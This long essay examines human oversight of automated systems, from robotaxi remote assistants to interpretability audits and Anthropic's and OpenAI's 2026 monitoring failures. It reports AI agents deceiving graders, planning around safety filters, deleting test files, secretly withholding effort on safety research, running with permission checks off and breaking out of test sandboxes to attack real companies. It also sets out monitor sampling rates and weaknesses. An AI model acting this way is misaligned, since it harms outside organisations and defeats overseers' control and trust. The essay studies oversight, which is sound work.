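Driverless cars have since entered commercial service, and most of the people who support them no longer watch continuously. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. When a car sends a question, an assistant from a shared pool answers it and returns to the pool, often within seconds. The car keeps driving itself and usually resolves the question before anyone replies.

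Tesla was changing how it monitored its robotaxis in February 2026, and reports from that month conflict. Sims, in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, wrote that every Tesla robotaxi still had a human monitor in it. The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* said that Tesla had reduced the number of monitors, and that some cars still needed a monitor or a second vehicle following them.

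Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that month how their remote staff worked. Motional's reply describes most clearly what a remote assistant sees. The car usually stops or slows down, then sends the assistant a summary of the situation and a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace. The assistant can use the car's outside cameras and sensors, but not those in the cabin. Tesla's assistants watch a queue of help requests and, as a last resort, can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph.

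Working conditions vary widely. May Mobility gives its assistants a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, keeps their phones out of reach, and blocks video streaming on their computers. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour shifts at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe even if nobody answers their requests.

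A remote assistant who waits for requests doesn't have to watch a steady system for hours, but depends on the car to recognise when it needs help. Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg, yet until 1.2 seconds before impact it always had a plan that it treated as safe, so a remote assistant would have had no request to answer. Waymo says that its assistants are not there to prevent imminent collisions, which the car must handle itself. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the company was expanding to 15 US cities and that its cars kept meeting situations for which they had no scripted response.

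Remote assistants can also introduce errors. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had said their cars would reject unsafe advice. None would tell the senator how often their remote staff intervene.

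## Findings from inside a model: the 2025 blind audit and its successors

Uber's operator could have seen Herzberg by looking up, but no overseer can tell what an AI model is computing by directly reading the numbers inside it. Interpretability research tries to turn those numbers into something a person can use. This adds a step between the model's computation and the overseer, and a mistake at that step can look just like a finding.

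### What the tools give a reader

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected partners, who use it to defend software against attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long public report on the model's abilities and safety, contains three kinds of evidence from inside the model.

The simplest is a score from a probe. Anthropic's researchers wanted one for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They wrote matched prompts that described the same situation, with and without a statement that it was a test, and computed

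v = (average activity on "test" prompts) − (average activity on the matched prompts).

The score is higher the more the model's activity at a later moment points in the direction v. A reader can conclude from a high score that the activity resembles what the "test" prompts produced, but not why it does. The probe might be detecting a formal tone that the prompts share, for example. Anthropic found this probe noisy and only weakly correlated with another method of detecting the same thing.

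The next kind of evidence is a labelled feature. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's activity down into many features, each active on only some text. A person or another model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and labels it. In one training episode, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active while Mythos Preview searched for files about how its work would be graded, which it eventually found.

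A label like this shows a reviewer where to look in a long transcript, but a feature can also become active because the model is reading about manipulation or writing a story about it. An active feature also doesn't show whether it is making misbehaviour more or less likely. In one session, Mythos Preview had searched for passwords it had not been given. When researchers replayed the session and strengthened a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model searched less and often refused to continue. In other settings, a moderate boost to such a feature made misbehaviour more likely.

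In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its analyses indicate a newer model, Mythos 5, is aware that some of its actions are transgressive as it takes them. The tools detect activity that also occurs when the model processes text about breaking rules, and "aware" is an interpretation of that activity.

The third kind is a written account. Anthropic trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to describe in words a model's internal activity at a single point in a text, and calls the result an activation verbalizer. In one episode, the model used macros despite instructions not to, and put a line at the top of its script stating that it had not used them. One of the verbalizer's descriptions of this line was "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The model's written reasoning never mentioned a grader.

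This kind of evidence is the easiest to read, and probably also the easiest to trust too much. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer's output can include false details, and regards a concept as well supported only if it recurs, especially at several points in the text. Repetition makes a random error unlikely but does not rule out a consistent bias, because a verbalizer biased toward reporting tests would also report them at many points. A better check is to run it on cases where the concept should be absent. Anthropic did this on about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work by its staff and found signs of evaluation awareness in only seven.

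The different kinds of evidence can conflict. In one session, a safety filter stopped the model from giving a program excessive permissions, and the model planned a way round the filter. Features for policy violation and secrecy became active, but the verbalizer described the model as treating its plan as legitimate. A reviewer would suspect deliberate concealment from the features alone, but an honest misjudgement from the descriptions alone. Anthropic concluded that the model represented the plan as getting round a check, but not as wrong.

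The lack of an active feature is weak evidence that a model isn't representing a concept. When the model deleted a test file in another episode, the verbalizer's output repeatedly mentioned grading, but no feature for grading was active. Anthropic suspects that its autoencoder was too small to have learned one. A reviewer who relied on the features would have seen no sign of grading.

### The 2025 blind audit

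In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams that did not know the aim to find it. The aim was reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The researchers also used adversarial training to teach the model to resist attempts to make it reveal the aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

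The paper also introduced a technique that later auditors have adopted. A chat model learns to hide its secret when it answers as the assistant, so an auditor has it write the user's next message instead. That message may draw on information that the model would not reveal in an answer. The technique requires no access to the model's internals.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the danger of Mythos Preview acting against its developer's intentions, identifies the model in the blind audit as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and reports that the investigators traced its behaviour to a cause. The audit is still Anthropic's only major exercise of this kind in which the company worked extensively to make the flaw hard to find.

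The audit shows that people can discover a concealed aim without knowing in advance what it is. Their success rate is much less certain, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model.

The teams also knew that there was something to find, so a team with no leads had every reason to keep looking. Someone who audits an ordinary model doesn't know this and has to decide when to stop. Since every team's model had something to find, the exercise could measure misses but not false alarms.

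This matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose that one model in 20 has a dangerous hidden aim, and that auditors find three-quarters of such aims and never raise a false alarm. The chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit is then 1.3%, by the formula for the dark brake light. But auditors who don't know whether there is anything to find may find fewer. If they find only a quarter of such aims, the chance is 3.8%, not much less than the 5% before the audit.

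A later exercise did include benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. But two benign models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

Anthropic's most recent exercise, as of April 2026, used a model trained to put flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed the model, but Anthropic's monitoring of its agents detected it. Anthropic considers the result consistent with its view that an audit can miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs under the audit's conditions. Even skilled reading of the model's internals would not have helped if the auditors never set up the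 situation that triggers the behaviour.

### Automated auditors

A human team can audit a model blind only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers at Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing, and tried them on the model from the 2025 audit and on new ones. One agent, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and it uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. The risk update counts this as a success, but notes that one of the three behaviours the agent missed, quietly underperforming on research tasks, is relevant to the risks it assesses.

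Anthropic has since used automated auditors in its assessments of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Mythos Preview, it ran 2,300 investigations based on about 1,150 scenarios. An investigator model played the users and simulated the tools. A judge model then scored the results on several dozen scales, so an overseer who reads the scores is relying on the judgement of both models.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much different tools help such an auditor. They trained models to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, one stronger than the other, which made 56 models in all. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each of them 16 times with each set of tools, making ten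 guesses at the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of the guesses was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the target's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but slightly lowered it for the models with the stronger training. Artificially pushing the target towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, because the target often admitted to faults it did not have and the agent pursued them.

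In a run with a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this good clue, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never guessed the behaviour. In another case, a summary accurately described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery. The agent had read the relevant information in both cases, so these are failures of interpretation in Gaube and colleagues' sense.

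The internal tools sometimes helped. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs using conversation alone, and in eight using the autoencoder, which revealed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that don't read the model's internals.

These success rates probably overstate the auditor's success, since a person who receives ten guesses still has to work out which one is right. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still found no clear gain for auditing agents from tools such as those that describe a model's activity in words. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that gains measured on planted behaviours may not carry over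 to behaviours that arise naturally.

### From an experiment to a release decision

If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, good test results show little about how it will behave in use. Taylor and colleagues report that this problem already threatens the validity of some audits. Anthropic investigated this problem in Mythos Preview in two ways and published the results.

Researchers ran the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns in the automated audit. They found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns, and the model had usually not mentioned it. Unspoken signs appeared in 28.7% of conversations and in more than half of whole investigations. The system card's list of key findings gives a single figure, about 29% of transcripts. All three figures describe the same data, but a reader could form quite different impressions depending on which one they saw.

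Second, they weakened the internal directions associated with evaluation awareness to see whether the model would behave worse. They also tried random directions to check whether any interference would have the same effect. The table follows what Anthropic wrote about this experiment.

| Where | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| System card, detailed results | In an early version of the model, cooperation with misuse rose most. Cooperation with harmful instructions and unprompted deception of users rose slightly. |
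| System card, summary of the experiment | Some misbehaviour rose modestly. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. |
| Risk update, evidence | Repeats the summary and adds that there is no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal hidden misalignment. |
| Risk update, conclusion on alignment | The experiment showed no increase in "risk-relevant behavior". |
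| Risk update, overall verdict | Risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". The experiment does not appear. |
| System card, release decision | Repeats the verdict. |

Most of these steps are defensible. The risk update excludes deliberate misuse by people, so the largest increase falls outside its scope, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception even after the intervention. But the description of the result changed from a small increase in deception to a limited effect, and then to no increase. The update's quotation from the system card also starts just after the sentence stating that the experiment used an earlier version of the model, so someone who read only the update would not learn this.

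The 29% figure is missing from the update's public text, parts of which Anthropic has redacted. Its absence may not have changed the conclusion, since Anthropic relies mainly on records of real use by its staff, where signs of evaluation awareness were rare. Still, a decision-maker would want to know that the model may have recognised the test in more than a quarter of the test conversations.

Qualifications can also disappear after publication. The risk update concludes "with moderate confidence" that the model has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, omitted those three words when it introduced this conclusion in a discussion of how reliable the assessment was.

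Anthropic says it limited the release largely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. The evidence from inside the model was one of several supports for a different judgement, that the danger from misalignment was low enough to go ahead with the release. The documents do not show which results the people who approved the release had read.

Anthropic reports that before letting staff use the model widely as an agent in February 2026, it held the model back for 24 hours while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick checks, including one on a version with its evaluation awareness suppressed. The specialists combined their results into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. The findings therefore quickly reached people with the authority to act. But the checks did not reveal the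 most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model. Anthropic later concluded that it had not tested the model enough on long tasks.

### Do explanations help reviewers catch mistakes?

A reviewer who receives a written account of a model's activity has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers have studied a similar problem in people who get advice and an explanation from an AI system. These people should catch more of the system's mistakes if the explanation exposes weak reasoning, but fewer if it mainly makes the advice sound convincing, which would be a form of automation bias.

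*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) supports the hopeful view. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with one of four kinds of AI help.

| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
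| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and an AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With AI-written explanations, both columns rose. If the explanations had only increased trust, the first would have risen and the second would have fallen. The figures imply that the AI was right on about 60% of the questions, so people in the other three groups would have done better by copying its answers. Those who saw AI-written explanations did better than the AI, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

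In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether an AI system's answers were true, using either passages from source documents or an explanation written by a language model. Both made them faster without reducing their overall accuracy. But participants were worse at detecting the AI's errors when given explanations, and they accepted more answers when checking was hard. The paper suggests that the passages helped people gather information, while the explanations also recommended a conclusion.

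A third experiment found neither effect. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with an AI system's help. Some saw explanations that identified the relevant evidence and showed how it supported the system's verdict or its degree of certainty, and others saw no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, found no significant difference in how often people followed wrong advice (p = 0.307), although participants rated the explanations as more helpful than no explanation.

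An optimist could fairly say that explanations tied to the evidence did not mislead anyone, unlike the smoother summaries that had persuaded people of false conclusions in earlier research. The pessimistic reading, also fair, is that people felt helped without becoming better at resisting bad advice. Both readings imply that a company shouldn't judge an interpretability tool by whether its reviewers like it.

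In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used an AI system to help them report illegal online content. Their accuracy fell most when the system's error was a near miss and least when its answer was out of scope. An activation verbalizer that gets the general subject right but invents a detail produces a near miss.

None of these experiments gave people an account of a model's internal activity, but the differences between the experiments suggest that reviewers should see the relevant part of the transcript along with any label or description, so they can check one against the other. This works when the model has done something visible, such as deleting a file. When the only sign of trouble is in the model's internal activity, reviewers can compare the outputs of different tools, but those tools may share the same faults.

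## Anthropic's 2026 monitoring gaps: events that produced no alarm

A reviewer can check a flag against the transcript only if a monitor has raised that flag. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering events up to 15 July. It describes how the company monitors its own use of its models, and several failures that its monitors did not catch. In most of these cases, Anthropic had the evidence, but nobody had a reason to look at it.

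### How much the monitors examine

Anthropic monitors its staff's use of Claude agents mainly offline, according to a company description that the commentator thezvi (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Claude Opus 4.6 reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.8 also reads what the agent received. How much they read depends on the kind of traffic and partly on the scaffold, the software that lets a model work as an agent.

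| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined | Chance of examining at least one of 10 harmful actions | Same for 100 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common scaffolds | Output only | All | 100% | 100% |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Tool use that might have a large effect, from the most common coding scaffolds | Input and output | 25% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
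| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| All traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, not consistently | 0.2% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated as if each action had the same independent chance, s, of being selected. The monitor then examines at least one of n harmful actions with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. A monitor that examines 0.2% of actions can therefore detect a behavior that agents repeat thousands of times, but it will almost certainly miss a harmful action that happens only once.

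Opus 4.8 also reads everything that the output-only monitor flags. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the report's security side, adds that about half of the text from agent scaffolds eventually reaches Opus 4.8.

A second program then removes common kinds of false alarm, summarises what is left, and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week and escalate some. According to thezvi, this filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. If nearly all flags are false, the researchers would have more than 9,000 cases a week to read without it. But in two of the categories Anthropic tested, the filter also discarded most of the true flags.

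How much this matters depends on which true flags the filter discards. Say an agent does the same harmful thing five times and is flagged each time. If the filter discards 60% of true flags at random, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the five reaches a researcher. But if it discards them because the behaviour resembles a common false alarm, it may discard all five.

Anthropic also acknowledges that its offline monitoring leaves out some agents and some non-coding work, that a model could in principle predict parts of what it leaves out, and that there are simple ways to turn it off. The company withheld the details from the public version. A METR employee spent three weeks testing the monitoring in February and March and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. thezvi at first found this reassuring, then decided it was not, because it means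 the worst known weaknesses were already there.

The monitors also depend on agents' written reasoning, which Anthropic had repeatedly damaged by accident. During training, the programs that calculate a model's reward sometimes had access to its reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. For Mythos Preview, this happened in 5.1% of training episodes. Anthropic believes this made the model's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, though it found no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

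### Eleven months without a filter

Outside vendors hire and vet the contractors who give Anthropic feedback on its models. In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with filters that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those filters did not run on any of the contractors' traffic. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges in that time, and that the vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

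There were no flags because a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use turned off both the filters and their log, so the lack of flags did not show that there had been nothing to flag.

The Next Web does not say how Anthropic discovered the problem. In the month the gap closed, the company learned from an outside tip about a different failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

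To find out what it had missed, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent through the platforms. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix weaknesses. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

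This is decent evidence about the 62 but weaker about the red-teamers. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 someone who wanted a weapon could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Such a person's questions would have looked like everyone else's. If one of the 378 transcripts was genuine, a random sample of 30 had about an 8% chance of including it. Staff also had no reason to read a conversation that Sonnet 5 had wrongly passed as harmless.

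Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and building a weapon would take sustained help. thezvi objects that a group might be stuck on a single problem that one conversation could solve. But Anthropic also wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" in its other systems.

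### Agents that nobody was logging

An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with access to very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's use of AI, and offline monitoring did not cover it. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and the monitors did not cover those agents either.

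One of the agents deleted a large number of running jobs on the cluster, which led people to discover the agents and shut them down. It is unclear how long the agents had been running by then.

Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. As ai.rud.is points out, the company cannot confirm this because it has no record to check. Deliberate sabotage would have left the same jobs missing. A company that discovers unmonitored agents only through the damage they do will mostly find those whose damage is obvious. If this agent had copied files instead of deleting jobs, people might never have learned that it was there.

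New controls would very likely stop an agent from skipping its permission checks in this way. But Anthropic's offline monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

### Three days of normal scores

Several Claude agents were working together on a safety experiment to find training data that looks harmless to a monitor but makes a model misbehave. They kept a shared notebook, and a program scored the data sets they produced. Researchers mostly followed the scores, the data sets and the agents' summaries.

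*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) describes an agent that reasoned it was being asked to get harmful data past safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish existing ones, and recorded this decision in a shared notebook. Other agents read the note and did the same. The scores stayed normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook, and found the explanation.

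In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the information was available, but nobody detected it. The agents had written their decision in plain words in a notebook that the researchers could open at any time. The researchers might have caught the note with a better monitor, or by reading the notebook every morning.

Anthropic was troubled that agents had withheld effort on safety research without people noticing, and that the behaviour had spread from one agent to another. thezvi is more sympathetic to Claude, since the task was to invent ways of making models misbehave, and thinks the agents should have been free to refuse openly. On either view, the researchers needed to know as soon as the first agent decided to withhold effort.

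Anthropic argues that its risk is low partly because people would notice if agents seriously slowed down its research. In this episode people did notice, within three days and without any alarm, but they already had an idea of how fast the work should go. On a project where they didn't, they might attribute slow progress to the difficulty of the problem, and agents that did not write down their reasons would be even harder to catch.

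### Evaluations that reached real companies

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff found worrying transcripts on the first day and stopped all such evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed since April.

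In each evaluation, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. A third broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

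Anthropic says it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, which Fortune (2026) describes as single test sessions in which a model works on a task and the company records its actions. The figure counts the runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, not those in which it did, as thezvi assumes. The three incidents involved six of these runs, or about one in 23,500. This is not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can, because many of the other runs may have had no internet connection.

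The review was also incomplete because an AI agent searching for the relevant transcripts missed the set that contained the January incident. Anthropic (2026) reports that its later search of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

In the January incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable, which made the task impossible. It tried to abort the task with a command, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times, and eventually broke into an outside organisation's systems. If the failed command had alerted someone, they could have ended the run before the attack.

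Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The table shows the results for its offline monitor and for auto mode, a feature of its coding product that blocks risky actions.

| Model | Offline monitor | Share of actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about half of the actions during the attack | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of the actions, so would probably have missed the incident | 66% |
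| Internal research model | Would have flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused | 7% |

The Mythos 5 result is the most worrying. The model kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat its actions as allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning from the transcript, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. But reasoning also exposed the internal research model, so a company would do well to run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that does not.

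Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake as the monitor. In July, they wrote that the models had believed they were in a simulation. They withdrew this claim in September, writing that they should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.

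The filters on Anthropic's released models would have stopped all three incidents, but the company does not use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they would flag almost every exercise. The exercise's instructions alone were enough to trigger them. The monitoring of internal agents did not make up for the missing filters. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents happened in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a monitor would have examined about four of the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 run. If it flagged 1% of what it examined, it had about a 4% chance of flagging anything.

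### What the February assessment left out

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026), for February, while the contractors' filters were still off. The report gave a rating of very low to the risk that the company's models would help someone make a known type of biological or chemical weapon. In August, Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and raised that rating to low.

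A small, overlooked channel can let through more dangerous requests than all of a filter's known weaknesses. Suppose a filter stops 95% of the dangerous requests it examines, but a tenth of all dangerous requests arrive through a channel where it is off. Out of 1,000 dangerous requests, the filter misses 45 of the 900 it examines, and the other 100 get through unexamined. The total is 145, almost three times the 50 that an assessor would expect if she thought the filter covered everything, and no amount of testing the filter would have corrected her estimate.

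The February report had also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as very low. It was written without knowledge of the incident weeks earlier, in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. In August, Anthropic raised this rating to low as well, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported very low, but it raised the rating because it was less certain.

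ai.rud.is attributes the change mainly to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had given models internet access on purpose. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute ran one challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs models took unauthorised action against real targets. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published its report, so one of the main reasons for its new rating was a finding that it knew about only second-hand.

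thezvi thinks that even low is too generous and leans towards medium. One of Anthropic's arguments is that its monitoring would reveal a model that was seriously misbehaving, and thezvi doubts this because nobody noticed the evaluation incidents for months. The objection is a strong one for evaluations. It is weaker for the ordinary work of Anthropic's staff, where the monitors examine much more. But the unlogged agents were doing ordinary work too, and the monitors did not cover them at all.

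### Remedies, and a letter from Congress

Anthropic announced most of its remedies on 31 August. Besides the classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test and alerts a human, Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its most advanced models. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. For the evaluations, it asked outside partners to follow these rules:

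- check before every evaluation that the test environment has no internet access, unless the evaluation needs it
- make sure that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it cannot
- tell the model what it may and may not do ("you should not access the internet"), instead of describing the environment in a way that may turn out to be false
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and have the monitor alert a person and end the run if the model goes out of bounds

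Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But it built the monitors after learning of three of the incidents, so this is a much easier test than catching something new. METR has agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to other transcripts and to employees. Anthropic will allow those employees to share confidential information with METR.

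*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests two easier precautions. A switch that turns off blocking should never turn off logging, and a company should regularly test its filters with examples they should catch. A monthly test on the contractor platforms would have exposed the missing filter within weeks, whereas Anthropic waited for real flags and took eleven months to find it.

On 2 September, Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to complain that the company had not properly answered his earlier questions. Casar (2026) objected that Anthropic had not released its logs or said what period, models or kinds of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered. He asked again how often Anthropic's models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year, and what its rules were for escalating incidents to leaders.

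Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, whether the companies had kept network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. The answers would show whether nobody had seen the activity or somebody had seen it and not passed it on. In its July report, Anthropic conceded that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, but did not say whose job that was.

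Casar's most serious charge was that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's September tests partly support him, since the offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5 even if it had examined every action. But the tests also suggest that the monitor would have caught Opus 4.7, the model with the most serious impact, if Anthropic had been running the monitor on those evaluations. By then Anthropic had published the full Mythos 5 transcript and the results of experiments that Casar had asked about.

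### Should companies publish their failures?

thezvi, who criticises most of the arguments in the August report, still came away with a slightly better view of Anthropic, because it had disclosed embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet. The failures would have happened either way, and outsiders can only learn from the ones they hear about. Anthropic says it publishes them partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps.

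The evaluation incidents are good evidence that one developer's disclosure can help another find its own incidents. Anthropic had held the transcripts for months, and OpenAI's disclosure led it to search them. If OpenAI had kept its incident secret, Anthropic might have gone on running the same faulty exercises, and the organisations its models had attacked might still not know.

However, publishing puts the company at a disadvantage. A developer that discloses three incidents gets letters from Congress about them, which it could have avoided by never searching its transcripts and so having nothing to disclose. Praise for openness offsets this a little, and a legal duty to search and report would offset it more.

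Readers also cannot tell how complete a voluntary account is. thezvi's favourable verdict depends on the published failures being a large and representative share of the total. Anthropic removed one incident from the public report entirely. It had asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5, with access to internal messages and documents, to review a draft. Claude judged the missing incident to be among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned, and argued that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details. It also criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but left the incident out. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the Risk Reports but had not done so for this one.

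## OpenAI's July 2026 Hugging Face incident: who knew what, and when

People at OpenAI, unlike those at Anthropic, had looked at some of the evidence, and they noticed parts of the problem at least three times before the company's agents attacked an outside organisation. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and prevent them from contacting each other, but many were exchanging messages through an internal software service, and some used it to get online.

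### What people knew on each date

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Who knew something | What they took it to be | Who did not know | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team that saw an agent using the message board, and agents getting online without permission | OpenAI does not say | Leaders of incident response, who still did not know of the board in early July | No known action |
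| 27 June | On-call responders, after a security alert | Activity from a hacking test, whose agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network | The same leaders | Responders advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Responders investigating an outage | A takeover of the software service | The same leaders, who did not know what the agents' messages meant | OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed the routes it had found |
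| 7 July | Whoever approved the restart | A problem that OpenAI had fixed | Nobody knew that other routes were open | Tests resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, and readers of its public statement | An attack by an autonomous AI agent system | OpenAI, which did not know that the agents were its own | Hugging Face's news reached OpenAI |
| 17 July | OpenAI staff who had heard the news | A security incident at a supplier | The same staff, about their own agents' part in it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data were affected |
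| 19 July | Responders, after another security alert | Unexpected behaviour by models in the hacking test | Everyone at OpenAI, about the link to Hugging Face | Responders began stopping the test |
| 20 July | Responders at both companies | An attack that OpenAI's agents had probably carried out | The public, until the next day | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test |

OpenAI does not say which team noticed the activity in May or whom it told. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company knew by late May that models under test were getting online. That is accurate if one team's knowledge counts as the company's, but OpenAI has published nothing showing that anyone with authority to halt the tests also knew.

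The 27 June alert concerned probing of other machines on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw, and also found the message board. They seem to have missed that agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before the alert, since OpenAI dates that discovery to 5 July. It was discovered only because the agents had used the service so heavily that it stopped working. If they had used it less, they might have kept control for much longer than nine days.

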